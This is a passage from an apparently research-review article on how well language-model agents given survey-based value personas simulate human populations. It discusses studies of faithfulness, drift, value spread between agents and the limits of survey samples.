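- Each of the ten answers helped on average, but not in every country. The post-materialism index improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

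The last result fits the doubts about whether the index can measure individuals. It also means a modeller can't assume a persona tested in one country will work in another.

### Would a regression do as well?

Nine of the 35 questions are close to the ten in the persona. Knowing how important God is to someone helps predict how important religion is to them, how often they attend services, whether they call themselves religious and how much they trust churches. Similarly, views on abortion and homosexuality help predict views on divorce and suicide, answers about signing petitions help predict answers about boycotts and demonstrations, and happiness helps predict life satisfaction.

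*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) used personas that state whether someone is low, middle or high on two World Values Survey (WVS) value indices, and measured how much those indices overlap with the test questions. Knowing a person's level on the self-expression index improved guesses about their answer to a gender-equality question by 7.0 percentage points, but that question is itself part of the index. The gain was 1.7 points for another question in the index and 0.1 points for a question outside it. The study therefore also reports its main results for only the four test questions that belong to neither index.

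Abels and colleagues do not report such a split. They show that value personas beat country prompts on most questions, so overlap with nine of them is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Results on the remaining questions would still be the better guide for predicting views on something unlike the ten map questions, such as a curfew.

A more serious gap is that the prompts were compared only with other prompts, not with an ordinary regression on the respondents' ten answers. To predict trust in the police in Ghana, for example, a researcher could estimate how the ten answers relate to such trust in other countries, then apply the formula to the Ghanaian respondents. This would use the same information about Ghana, cost almost nothing and give the same result every time.

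Evidence is mixed on whether language models given people's values predict a population's answers better than standard statistical methods do. In Wang's study, averages from neighbouring countries predicted levels much better than small language models without value personas. Wang also cites a study of life satisfaction in 64 countries, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in which regression outperformed four language models. However, Abels and colleagues cite work by Miranda and Balbi on US data, in which prompts containing people's value positions gave better population averages than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. Until someone compares regression with value-based prompts on the same countries and questions, regression is the safer choice for any question that surveys have already asked elsewhere.

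Language models have a clearer advantage over regression on questions that no survey has included, because there are no answers to fit a regression to. Modellers often need answers to such questions. However, tests on WVS questions may overstate how well a model would do on new ones, because the WVS has published its results for decades and models may have learned some of them in training. Abels and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that models may reproduce the well-studied Inglehart-Welzel associations more easily than less documented ones.

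The method also needs a survey that has asked the target population the ten values questions. It can extend that survey to new questions but can't replace it.

### Restoring the missing variety

Language models tend to give answers that are too alike. In Wang's study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers within a country was about 60 per cent of the real one. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports the same problem for well-being, although the models largely preserved the relation between well-being and socioeconomic circumstances. In Abels and colleagues' tests, answers varied more with value personas than with country prompts, but still much less than real people's answers.

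*The Limits of Simulated Societies* points out that a persona doesn't fully determine a person's answers, so a model that gives its best guess for each persona will produce answers that vary less than real people's. If the facts in a persona correlate at .21 with the real answers, as five demographic facts did in Wang's data, the best linear guesses have only 21 per cent of the real standard deviation. Qwen's answers varied about three times as much as that, which is still too little for a simulation, and almost all of the variation was random, so they were also too noisy for predicting individuals.

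A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. On an ordered scale this also pulls the average towards the middle, so it can make the predicted average worse. Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second term:

new weight of answer r = (old probability of r)^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. A temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out. The method then chooses β to restore the original average. The table shows an invented example with four possible answers, T = 2 and β ≈ 0.18.

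| Answer | Original | Temperature only | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 81% | 56% | 57% |
| 4 | 9% | 19% | 23% |
| Average | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Abels and colleagues estimated T for each question from all the other questions, so that the correction was not fitted to the question they were testing. The corrected distributions matched human ones much more closely, but by design the errors in the averages stayed the same. Estimating T requires real answers to at least some questions, and the same T may not suit a very different topic.

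The correction also doesn't show which people should hold the less common opinions. It treats each question separately, so it has the same drawback as drawing an agent's values and opinions separately. More agents will distrust the police and more will distrust the courts, but they will often be different agents. The correction is adequate for estimating how many people hold a view, but less suitable for simulating a protest movement, which depends on how many people hold several views at once.

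### Telling a model which Schwartz value matters

Researchers who use Schwartz's theory have mostly tested a simpler persona, which names one value that matters greatly to the person. In an early study, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. One prompt contained only the questionnaire. Three others added a person's name, random demographic facts, or a short character sketch that the model had written. The fifth, the "Value Anchor", added a phrase expressing one of the 19 values, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

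Rozen and colleagues then mapped the correlations between the 19 values and measured how far each value lay from its place on the human map. The table gives the sum of the squared distances for five of the models at temperature 0. A lower sum means a closer match to the human map.

| Model | Questionnaire only | Name | Demographics | Character sketch | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
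| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The Value Anchor came closest to Schwartz's circle for every model in the table. Rozen and colleagues explain that this is because the models gave the named value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle fairly high scores and the opposite values the lowest, roughly following a wave.

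Such a wave is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that an agent whose named value lies at angle a rates the value at angle θ above or below its average by cos(θ − a). If the agents' named values are spread evenly round the circle, then across the whole population:

correlation between two values = cos(angle between them)

Ten values spaced evenly around a circle are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours would correlate at .81 and opposites at −1. The result therefore depends on both the model's associations between values and the researcher's decision to space the named values evenly. Real people's values conflict far less sharply. In the raw German ESS data, even achievement and benevolence correlate positively.

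### Seven models and five ways to mix a population

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended this approach to seven open models, the 40-item values questionnaire and several measures of behaviour. Their prompts name one of the ten values and define it, for example: "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." They then combined the answers into populations in five ways. The average similarity to the human circle, where 1 is a perfect match, was:

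- .79 with equal shares of the ten values
- .81 with each value's share among people who have a dominant value
- .82 with the people who have no dominant value, about 53 per cent of the population, spread equally over the ten values
- .83 with a model that received no value standing in for those people
- .79 with more weight on the values that each model simulated best

Using human proportions helped only a little. The fourth population's result also suggests that a population can score well on the circle without having a realistic range of people. More than half of the agents in the fourth population come from one unchanged prompt, and Rozen and colleagues had found that a prompt with no persona tends to produce either very little variation or inconsistent answers. The calculation also rescales the model's map to fit the human one, so it mostly ignores how strong the correlations are.

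Yehudai and colleagues calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour among the agents and compared these correlations with published human results. With the fourth population, the agreement averaged .78 for a game about giving money away, .73 for everyday behaviour, .64 for personality traits, .45 for choosing charitable causes and .39 for helping and sharing. Qwen3-235B had the highest average, at .68.

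These figures measure whether values and behaviours are related in the same pattern among agents as among people, not whether the relations are equally strong. If benevolence correlated at .05, .10 and .20 with three behaviours among people and at .20, .40 and .80 among agents, the agreement would be a perfect 1, even though the agents' correlations were four times too high. This matters for a simulation because values usually predict human behaviour only weakly. The human figures are also uncertain, since those for the money game come from only 46 Israeli students.

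### Is the test circular?

Testing the agents this way is partly circular. The prompt for universalism mentions protecting nature, and the questionnaire then asks about someone who cares for nature. A high score there shows only that the model followed the instruction. The everyday behaviour questionnaire has a similar problem, because it lists behaviours chosen to express particular values.

The scores on the other values are more informative. A prompt about power doesn't mention kindness, so a low benevolence score reflects an association the model has learned. But the model may have learned that association from descriptions of Schwartz's theory, published since 1992, rather than from how people talk and act. In that case, agents would behave as the theory predicts people will, and a simulation could not test the theory. Yehudai and colleagues found that the expected oppositions appeared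 less consistently when the prompt named the value without defining it, so the models rely at least partly on the definition.

A stricter test would give the model a real person's value scores and compare its other answers with that person's. Yehudai and colleagues came closer to this by replacing the named value with a completed questionnaire, though the questionnaires were filled in by models playing people with a named value, not by real respondents. The table shows how well, on average, the results agreed with the relations between values and behaviour found in people.

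| Model | Named value | Completed questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | .62 | .18 | .56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | .51 | .48 | .54 |
| Llama 3 8B | .51 | .18 | .37 |
| Llama 3 70B | .63 | .61 | .66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .65 | .61 | .67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .66 | .68 | .68 |
| Qwen3-235B | .56 | .17 | .41 |
| Average | .59 | .42 | .56 |

The middle column is the most relevant to a modeller, because surveys supply completed questionnaires and many respondents have no dominant value to name. Three models handled the questionnaire well. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the seven, did worst, so a modeller has to test the particular model rather than rely on its size. Abels and colleagues found that sentences work better than raw answers, so describing each value's importance in words might help.

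### Predicting one respondent's other answers

A simulated population can have the right distribution of answers even when individual agents don't answer like the people they simulate (*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, 2026). In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the match for individuals by summarising much more of the WVS. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 expert roles, one for demographics and 13 for topics such as religion, migration, trust and economic values. Each expert turned a respondent's answers on its topic into a short description, and the 14 descriptions formed the persona.

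When agents representing 480 people from 12 countries filled in the World Values Survey, 90.8 per cent of their answers matched those the people had given. The scoring was lenient, since answers only had to fall in the same general range. More importantly, the agents' personas already contained summaries of the people's answers, so this tests whether the summaries kept the information. They lost some of it, particularly on economic values, where only 78.5 per cent of answers matched. A modeller who uses such summaries should keep the original answers as well.

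The harder test removed one topic from the persona and asked the agent about it. Accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent, and to 54.8 per cent when the persona also lacked demographics. Converting each answer into a separate statement gave an accuracy of 52.1 per cent. In a smaller test with 60 respondents, copying the questions and answers into the prompt gave 53.0 per cent, and turning them into a life story gave 54.5 per cent.

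The expert summaries seem to help mainly in some countries. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 67.8 per cent in Britain but only from 58.2 to 58.3 per cent in Egypt. Wang, Ren and colleagues did not report the accuracy of always guessing each country's most common answer. The agents were more accurate on topics where people largely agree, but such guesses would be too. Given how models compared with a demographic lookup in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, an accuracy of 57.4 per cent may be no better than guessing the most common answer.

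Agents can answer much more accurately when they are given richer information about each person. In work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, cited in Wang's ESS study, agents based on interviews or people's own survey answers reproduced those people's answers 82 to 86 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Few values surveys collect information as detailed as an interview.

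Two other recent sets of value profiles were built for testing models, and a modeller would have to adapt them before using them as a population. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) calculates centred scores on 19 values for 959 Americans who completed the 57-item questionnaire, then selects the 152 people whose profiles differ most. This selection covers a wide range of values but would give a simulated town far too many unusual residents, so a modeller should start from all 959. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten characteristics such as religiosity, trust and happiness. Some of these combinations are common in real populations and others almost absent, so a modeller would have to select personas in the proportions that a survey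 shows.

Answers also depend on whether the model gets the questions together or one at a time. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o mini the PVQ-RR 300 times with the same neutral persona. When they asked all 57 questions in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached an alpha of .60. When they asked each question in a separate prompt, none did.

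This is what one would expect if the model makes up a slightly different person each time. When the questions are all in one prompt, later answers can follow from earlier ones, so each run describes a fairly consistent person. Answers to separate prompts share only the persona, and a neutral persona contains no information about values. An agent that answers questions separately will therefore be consistent only on what its persona covers. If the persona includes how much someone values security but not whether they trust the police, the agent may trust the police in one answer and distrust them in the next. A modeller can reduce this inconsistency by asking related questions together or by adding the agent's earlier answers to its persona.

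## Do language-model agents act on the values they are given and keep them?

Language-model agents don't reliably act on the values they are given. In conversation, many don't express their persona's values even at the start. In simple choices, though, they may follow a value much more rigidly than people do. Whether they keep their values when talking to other agents seems to depend largely on their instructions.

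### From questionnaires to choices

An agent told that it values security will say so on a questionnaire. In a conversation about pensions, it has to work out what valuing security implies while also following instructions about its age, job and way of speaking.

Even the more favourable evidence comes mostly from questionnaires. Yehudai and colleagues found, for example, that agents with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed with conservative political statements more often than other agents did, as research on people would predict. But agreeing with a statement is still self-description. Only one of their behavioural tests, a game about giving money away, required agents to make a trade-off.

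Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, instead used everyday dilemmas from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. They had language models write possible actions that each expressed one of Schwartz's values. Ten models and 47 Americans repeatedly chose among four such actions and also completed the 40-item values questionnaire. For the models, a value's importance on the questionnaire correlated at only .32 with how often they chose actions expressing it. The correlation for people was .41, but each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is little evidence that people were more consistent.

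With no value assigned, the models made almost identical choices. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least .99, whereas for pairs of people it ranged from −.79 to .98. Huang and colleagues then told four of the models to act as someone who strongly holds a particular value. The models correctly identified the action that matched the value 88.7 per cent of the time, but chose it slightly less often when acting as that person. The largest average drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

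Huang and colleagues see this drop as resistance to role-play. For a simulation, the bigger problem seems to be that the agents still act on their main value in more than 80 per cent of dilemmas. That makes them far more predictable than people, whose values only weakly predict any single act.

A small test in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o played an IT professional deciding how to spend the evening after an exhausting day, with self-direction fixed at 0.9 and hedonism varied from 0.2 to 0.6. It chose the gym over rest almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93 per cent of the time at 0.6. The test had no human comparison, and exercise isn't an obvious expression of self-direction. Still, a modeller who copies graded scores from a survey needs agents whose behaviour changes gradually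 with those scores, and GPT-4o's choices hardly changed.

### Tick-box and free-text answers

The values a model appears to have also depend on how someone asks about them. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) put the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions to five models in four ways. The models played a married, highly educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. When GPT-4o played the German, it rated the importance of God at 6 on a scale where 10 meant "very important". When the scale was reversed, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale.

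The other two versions replaced the scale with a statement, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and asked for an opinion in free text. One told the model to take a clear stance and the other to express itself freely. GPT-4o then converted the text into a survey answer. The table shows how closely the answers matched Germany's survey results when the prompts were in English. A perfect match scores 100, and close answers get partial credit.

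| Model | Original scale | Reversed scale | Free text, clear stance | Free text, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 75 | 60 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 75 | 59 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 64 | 60 | 75 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56 | 66 | 62 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 75 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. That holds for three of the five models here, but DeepSeek-R1 did much better with the original scale, and GPT-4o did slightly better with it. For Bangladesh, free text had no clear advantage. It is more certain that the form of the question can change a model's score by 10 to 30 points.

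About 5 per cent of free-text answers for Germany and 5 to 7 per cent for the United States took no position, mostly on God and abortion. None did so for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues interpret these answers as a sign of secular, individualistic cultures, in which people treat such matters as private. But some of the answers were statements that an AI has no opinions, which reflect the model's training rather than the views of Germans. Good tick-box answers may not carry over to conversation, so a modeller whose agents will talk to one another should test their values in conversation.

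### Values in conversation

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) ran such a test in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, using 1,238 personas based on respondents to the seventh wave of the WVS. They used each respondent's answers to the ten map questions to assign a high, medium or low position on both Inglehart-Welzel axes. Each persona included these positions and a short biography covering age, country, education, work, religion and other details. They also randomly assigned each agent a communication style, which could be persuasive, receptive, both or neither.

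The agents held 3,895 private conversations, each between two agents from different cultural backgrounds. Each agent took part in about six on average. The 15 topics, three for each of five occupational groups, included water limits for farmers, remote work, the cost of university and the retirement age. At each turn, an agent estimated its partner's values, judged the partner's argument, decided whether to adapt or hold its position, and wrote up to 30 words. After each conversation, it stored a summary that it could use in later ones.

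Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each agent's statements on a five-point scale for each axis, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history. Under the strict measure, an agent assigned traditional values counted as faithful only if Gemini rated it as leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient measure also accepted "balanced". An agent counted as having drifted if its rating for the whole history differed from its rating for the first two conversations.

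| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Later drift, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents therefore failed the strict measure from the start, and few changed much afterwards. The errors also distorted the population as a whole, as the next table shows.

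| Position | Assigned | GPT-4o, end | Gemini 2.5 Flash, end | Gemma 4 E4B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival values | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The largest shift was among agents with traditional values who should have been in the middle of the survival axis but ended up at its survival end. Some rare combinations, such as secular values with survival values, also became more common. A simulated town built this way would have too few moderates, and moderates may well decide a close vote on a curfew.

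A persuasive communication style multiplied the odds of an agent being unfaithful by about 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 for GPT-4o. If half of a group of agents were otherwise unfaithful, a persuasive style would raise that share to 77 per cent for Gemini and Gemma and 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Differences between the respondents can't easily explain this effect, because Atif and colleagues assigned styles at random. They suspect that a model told to persuade produces generally effective arguments instead of ones that fit the persona.

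### Do demographic details get in the way?

Atif and colleagues repeated the simulation with 82 agents whose personas contained no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was higher than in the full simulation, at 71 per cent for GPT-4o (up 27 points), 68 per cent for Gemini (up 24) and 39 per cent for Gemma (up 7). Drift rose slightly, to between 4 and 9 per cent. GPT-4o now kept its share of moderates, but Gemini and Gemma still lost theirs.

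These results aren't fully comparable with those of the full simulation, because the 82 agents were spread evenly over the nine combinations of positions. Only about 11 per cent were assigned the middle of both axes, compared with 19.8 per cent in the full simulation. Agents assigned a middle position were less often faithful, so this change alone would improve the results. It probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the mix changed in the same way for Gemma, which improved much less.

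If the rest of the gain is real, modellers face a trade-off. Agents need ages, jobs and religions to represent a city, but these details seem to bring in the model's learned associations with such people, which compete with the assigned values. Longer demographic personas did slightly worse in Wang's ESS test, which is consistent with this.

### How much of the failure is real?

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is the weakest part of the study. Two people from different cultural backgrounds assessed 40 of the conversations, and Atif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the two assessors and Gemini was .41. One assessor's agreement with Gemini was .67 and the other's was .35. GPT-5.2, which they also considered as a judge, reached only .10.

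Such errors can make faithful agents look unfaithful. If an agent has to match on both axes and the judge reads each axis correctly 80 per cent of the time, only .80 × .80 = 64 per cent of perfectly faithful agents would pass. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate. Random errors by the judge don't easily explain why persuasive agents did so much worse, though persuasive speech may also be harder to judge.

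The choice of topics could also explain much of the apparent shift towards survival values. None of the topics is about God, abortion, homosexuality or national pride, which are central to the map. Many concern income, prices or jobs, and the judge's instructions define survival values partly as concern for economic security. A real person in the middle of that axis would probably also talk about money when discussing unemployment benefits. To check how much the topics matter, researchers would need to have the same judge assess real WVS respondents discussing them.

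The axes, which Inglehart and Welzel built to compare countries, also describe individuals poorly. Someone in the middle of the traditional axis may be devout but favour legal abortion, or may have mild views on both religion and abortion. The persona contains only the person's position on the axes, so the model has to invent the opinions behind it. Giving agents the respondent's ten answers as sentences, as Abels and colleagues did, might work better in conversation too.

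All three models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and Gemma 4 E4B is small even for its generation. Stronger models may well combine a biography, a style and a set of values more successfully. But Yehudai and colleagues found that larger models aren't always better at using the values they are given.

The low drift is limited evidence that agents keep their values, because two features of the study made the judge less likely to find a difference. The prompt described values as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change, so agents were partly instructed to keep theirs. The judge also assessed the first two conversations and the whole history, which included those two, in a single response.

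### A community with one value changed

If agents act on a value, changing it should change what happens to the group. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated community of 25 agents played by GPT-4o. Each agent starts with seven to nine units of resources, uses about one unit a day, and drops out when it has none left. Every day it can work in one of three factories, explore, invest in creating a new resident, or do nothing. It can also send messages, give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another agent. A successful attack eliminates the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

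The factories make coordination worthwhile:

output = capacity ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))

The workers share the output equally, and total capacity is 25 units. If the three factories had equal capacities and the agents split evenly among them, each agent would receive about 0.67 units a day, too little to survive for long. If the agents merged the three factories into one, each agent would receive about 1.0 units a day.

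Zhang and colleagues changed one Schwartz value at a time, using a short prompt that told every agent either to hold the value or to reject it. They compared the results with a community that received no value prompt:

- When agents rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed.
- When agents stressed power or stimulation, it stayed low.
- When agents rejected tradition, it grew briefly and then levelled off.
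- Conformity made almost no difference.

A second model, Mistral Medium, produced broadly similar patterns. A value's effect on population did not always match its effect on behaviour. GPT-5 searched the logs for acts such as cooperation, betrayal and deception. Communities that stressed power had more betrayal and deception. Communities that stressed tradition had smaller populations but more cooperation and more equal resources. Stressing benevolence also went with more flattery and slightly lower output per agent.

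The share of agents holding a value also mattered, but its effect was not proportional. In communities of 15 agents, the population dropped sharply once about a quarter of them rejected benevolence. Zhang and colleagues call such points thresholds, but the thresholds' exact positions are uncertain because there were only three runs at each level.

These results show that value prompts can have large effects on a group, but they provide little evidence about human communities. The prompt for rejecting benevolence told agents to be indifferent to other people's needs and focus on their own advantage, which comes close to prescribing the behaviour that followed. It also lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score on a values questionnaire from 5.5 to 1.2 on a six-point scale. Benevolence scores differ far less between European countries, and no known society resembles a town where everyone scores 1.2.

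Changing one value also changed others, but only about half of the related values moved in the direction Schwartz's circle predicts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can't change a single value in isolation, so the collapse may not be due to benevolence alone. A more useful experiment for simulating a real city would shift the agents' scores by a few tenths of a point and keep the survey's spread.

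### How one agent's values spread to others

A modeller also needs to know what happens when agents with different values influence one another. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this for 56 specific values from Schwartz's older questionnaire. An agent read five other agents' answers to a yes-or-no question about a value and then gave its own. Liu and colleagues prompted some of the five to take an extreme position, and a language model scored all the answers from 0 to 10. They then fitted a straight line:

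agent's score = β × average score of the answers it read + constant

With a β of 0.6, an agent's score falls by 3 points when the average of the answers it reads falls by 5. The mean β over all values ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. For Qwen3-8B, self-transcendence values were the most resistant to change, with a β of 0.45, while the other three higher-order values each had a β slightly above 0.60. Agents changed more when they read answers from varied perspectives than when the answers all sounded alike.

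The shifts were still about a third as large when the other agents sounded confident without expressing the value, so part of this influence was unrelated to values.

Small differences in β matter over several rounds. Liu and colleagues followed three values, with β at 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, through successive groups of agents, with each group reading the previous group's answers. If each round passed on exactly the fraction β, then 94, 21 and 2 per cent of the original change would remain after three rounds. The experiment showed the same ordering, with the first change persisting and the last disappearing early. A changed agent also had more influence when it was central in the network and could reach many others, and less when it was reading many unchanged agents.

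In a more realistic test, one agent planned an opinion piece, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Liu and colleagues told only the planner to value national security. The final text scored 7.0 out of 7 for that value, compared with 4.0 without that instruction. The result shows that a value can pass easily through a chain of agents, but not that the later agents adopted it, since their job was to develop the planner's outline.

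Liu and colleagues' agents seem much easier to influence than Atif and colleagues', but the two studies gave them very different instructions. Atif and colleagues assigned their agents values, told them that values change slowly, and had them talk to one partner at a time. Liu and colleagues assigned no values in their standard setup, showed agents several answers to the question they had to answer, and asked for an "updated answer". Telling these agents to prioritise their own stance generally made them less susceptible to influence.

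A modeller can therefore make agents stubborn or impressionable by rewording a prompt. Choosing the right setting requires data on people, such as repeated surveys of the same respondents. The one-year correlations from the German panel provide one target. If agents' scores change much more in a simulated year than the panel members' scores did in a real one, the agents are too easily swayed. If the agents' scores hardly change at all, the prompt has probably made them too rigid.

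## Whose values does a simulated population reflect?

A simulated population reflects the people who answered a survey, and only the values the survey measured. Averaging removes some of the differences between those people, and a language model, if the simulation uses one, adds its own tendencies. Even an undistorted population would show only what people say they value now, which may not be what a policy should serve.

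### Who answered the survey

The European Social Survey (ESS) samples only private households, which leaves out people in nursing homes, barracks and prisons. Its sampling guidelines (European Social Survey, 2022) also exclude students in halls of residence, because a hall is not a private dwelling and the students no longer count as members of their parents' households. Population registers, which many countries sample from, may also lack recent immigrants and people without legal status. In Switzerland, the tenth round of the ESS covered only people who spoke German, French or Italian.

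National teams in the World Values Survey also differ in which residents they include. For the seventh wave, the New Zealand team sampled from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents but not people on temporary visas. The Russian team included migrants and temporary residents.

The effect of leaving a group out of a simulation depends on the policy being tested. Aguilera and colleagues gave their Barcelona agents ages from 15 to 74 because the available values surveys covered only those ages. Older Europeans care more about tradition and less about excitement, so the simulated population will be slightly too adventurous on average. That hardly affects a model of parking charges. But a test of a plan for heatwaves or home care would leave out the city's oldest residents, who may need the plan most.

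Many of the people a survey selects don't take part. The European Social Survey's *ESS11 country documentation report* gives response rates of 39 per cent for Austria and 32 per cent for Belgium in the 2023/24 round. At 46 per cent of the Austrian addresses, the household refused before the interviewer had chosen whom to interview. Interviewers completed 2,354 interviews in Austria, and language barriers prevented interviews at another 69 addresses. Interviewers may not interview a willing relative or neighbour in place of someone who refuses. This rule keeps the sample from filling up with whoever is at home, but the views of those who refused are still missing.

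The resulting error is:

error in the average = share who didn't take part × (average of those who did − average of those who didn't)

If Belgians who didn't take part scored 0.3 points lower on universalism than those who did, the survey's average would be 0.68 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20 points too high. Weighting gives more influence to respondents from groups that took part less often, such as people with little schooling. It removes only the part of the gap that comes from the characteristics used to set the weights. If those accounted for a third of the gap, an error of about 0.14 would remain, and adjusting for age or education would not reveal it.

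Weights also correct for household size. Britain, Portugal and Ireland have sampled addresses and interviewed one person at each. If a city had equal numbers of homes with one adult and homes with four, 80 per cent of its adults would live in the larger homes but give only half the interviews. A modeller who copies respondents and ignores the weights will therefore create too many people who live alone and too few from large households.

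Some countries are missing from the survey data. The World Values Survey aimed to cover 80 countries in its seventh wave, but GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 66 countries and territories for it, or 92 when combined with the European Values Study. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) mentions the Afrobarometer and the Arab Barometer as alternatives, but each covers only one region.

Simulating more agents doesn't make up for people missing from the survey data. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated how opinions spread through a network of a billion agents. Most of the project's profiles came from 96,125 WVS records, but the billion-agent run used a pool of only 10,000 profiles, so each had about 100,000 copies. Across five runs, the shares of agents holding each opinion typically varied by less than 0.01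 per cent of their average. That precision comes from the number of agents and doesn't show how well the 10,000 profiles represent humanity. The WVS also interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries, so a random draw from its records, without population weights, would give New Zealand far too much influence relative to China.

### Which differences the questions record

Schwartz's and Inglehart-Welzel's theories each determine which differences between people a simulation can contain. Two women could give the same answers to all 21 portraits in the PVQ-21 and all ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, even though one would never sell her grandparents' land and the other would readily do so. A modeller using those answers would give them identical values.

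Critics object that the map can make other societies look as if they were at earlier stages of Western Europe's development. Inglehart and Welzel link movement up and to the right to economic development, and the countries in the top right corner include Norway and Sweden. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI, prefers the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's theory of multiple modernities, according to which societies build different modern cultures and institutions instead of adopting a single Western model. It also cites evidence that trust in AI can be higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, which counts against the expectation that secular, liberal publics are the most open to new things. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports another criticism, that such maps treat each nation as culturally uniform.

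Abels and colleagues defend the axes by pointing out that independent studies have found similar dimensions at different times. Inglehart and Welzel deny that modernisation means Westernisation or that it is linear. Their data give them some support, since Japan is more secular-rational than the United States, and economic conditions explained only a third of the variation between countries on the traditional axis.

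This is good support for the map as a description of how countries differ. It is weaker support for the historical account, because finding the same two dimensions in every wave doesn't show that countries move along them in one direction. A modeller can use today's positions without accepting that account. But if a modeller runs a simulation for 40 years and shifts Ghanaian agents towards self-expression values as their incomes rise, they have assumed the account is true, so the result isn't evidence for it.

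Schwartz's theory seems less prone to cultural bias because it derives its values from needs that all people share. Schwartz also asked researchers in various countries to add values they thought his list lacked, and these fitted into the existing ten values. However, a value can correlate with benevolence and still require quite different behaviour. For instance, the Confucian duty to one's parents may oblige a man to support a father he dislikes, which his benevolence score, a measure of kindness to people close to him, would not predict.

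The values a survey finds can depend greatly on who writes the questions. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Bond and an international team based a questionnaire on values that Chinese scholars considered fundamental, and gave it to students in 22 countries. Three of its four dimensions resembled those that Geert Hofstede had found with Western questions. The fourth, which included thrift, persistence and respect for status, resembled none of his, and Hofstede later added a version of it to his scheme.

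Other schemes divide values differently. Moral Foundations Theory, which Greco and colleagues use alongside the Inglehart-Welzel map, includes a concern for purity that neither the map nor the PVQ-21 measures directly. Aguilera and colleagues mention theories of multiculturalism and the struggle for recognition as further sources of agents' motives. Including every scheme isn't practical, and even a longer list would depend on someone's choice of what to include. For a particular policy, though, a modeller can ask local people what is at stake and add a few questions about it. If a city plans to move a cemetery, a question about duties to the dead will probably be more useful than a more precise measure of conformity.

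### What averaging removes

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* describes the WVS as representing a country's mainstream views, not all of its views. This is true of the national averages, but the individual records also include people who disagree with the mainstream. A modeller who replaces the records with a summary loses those people's views.

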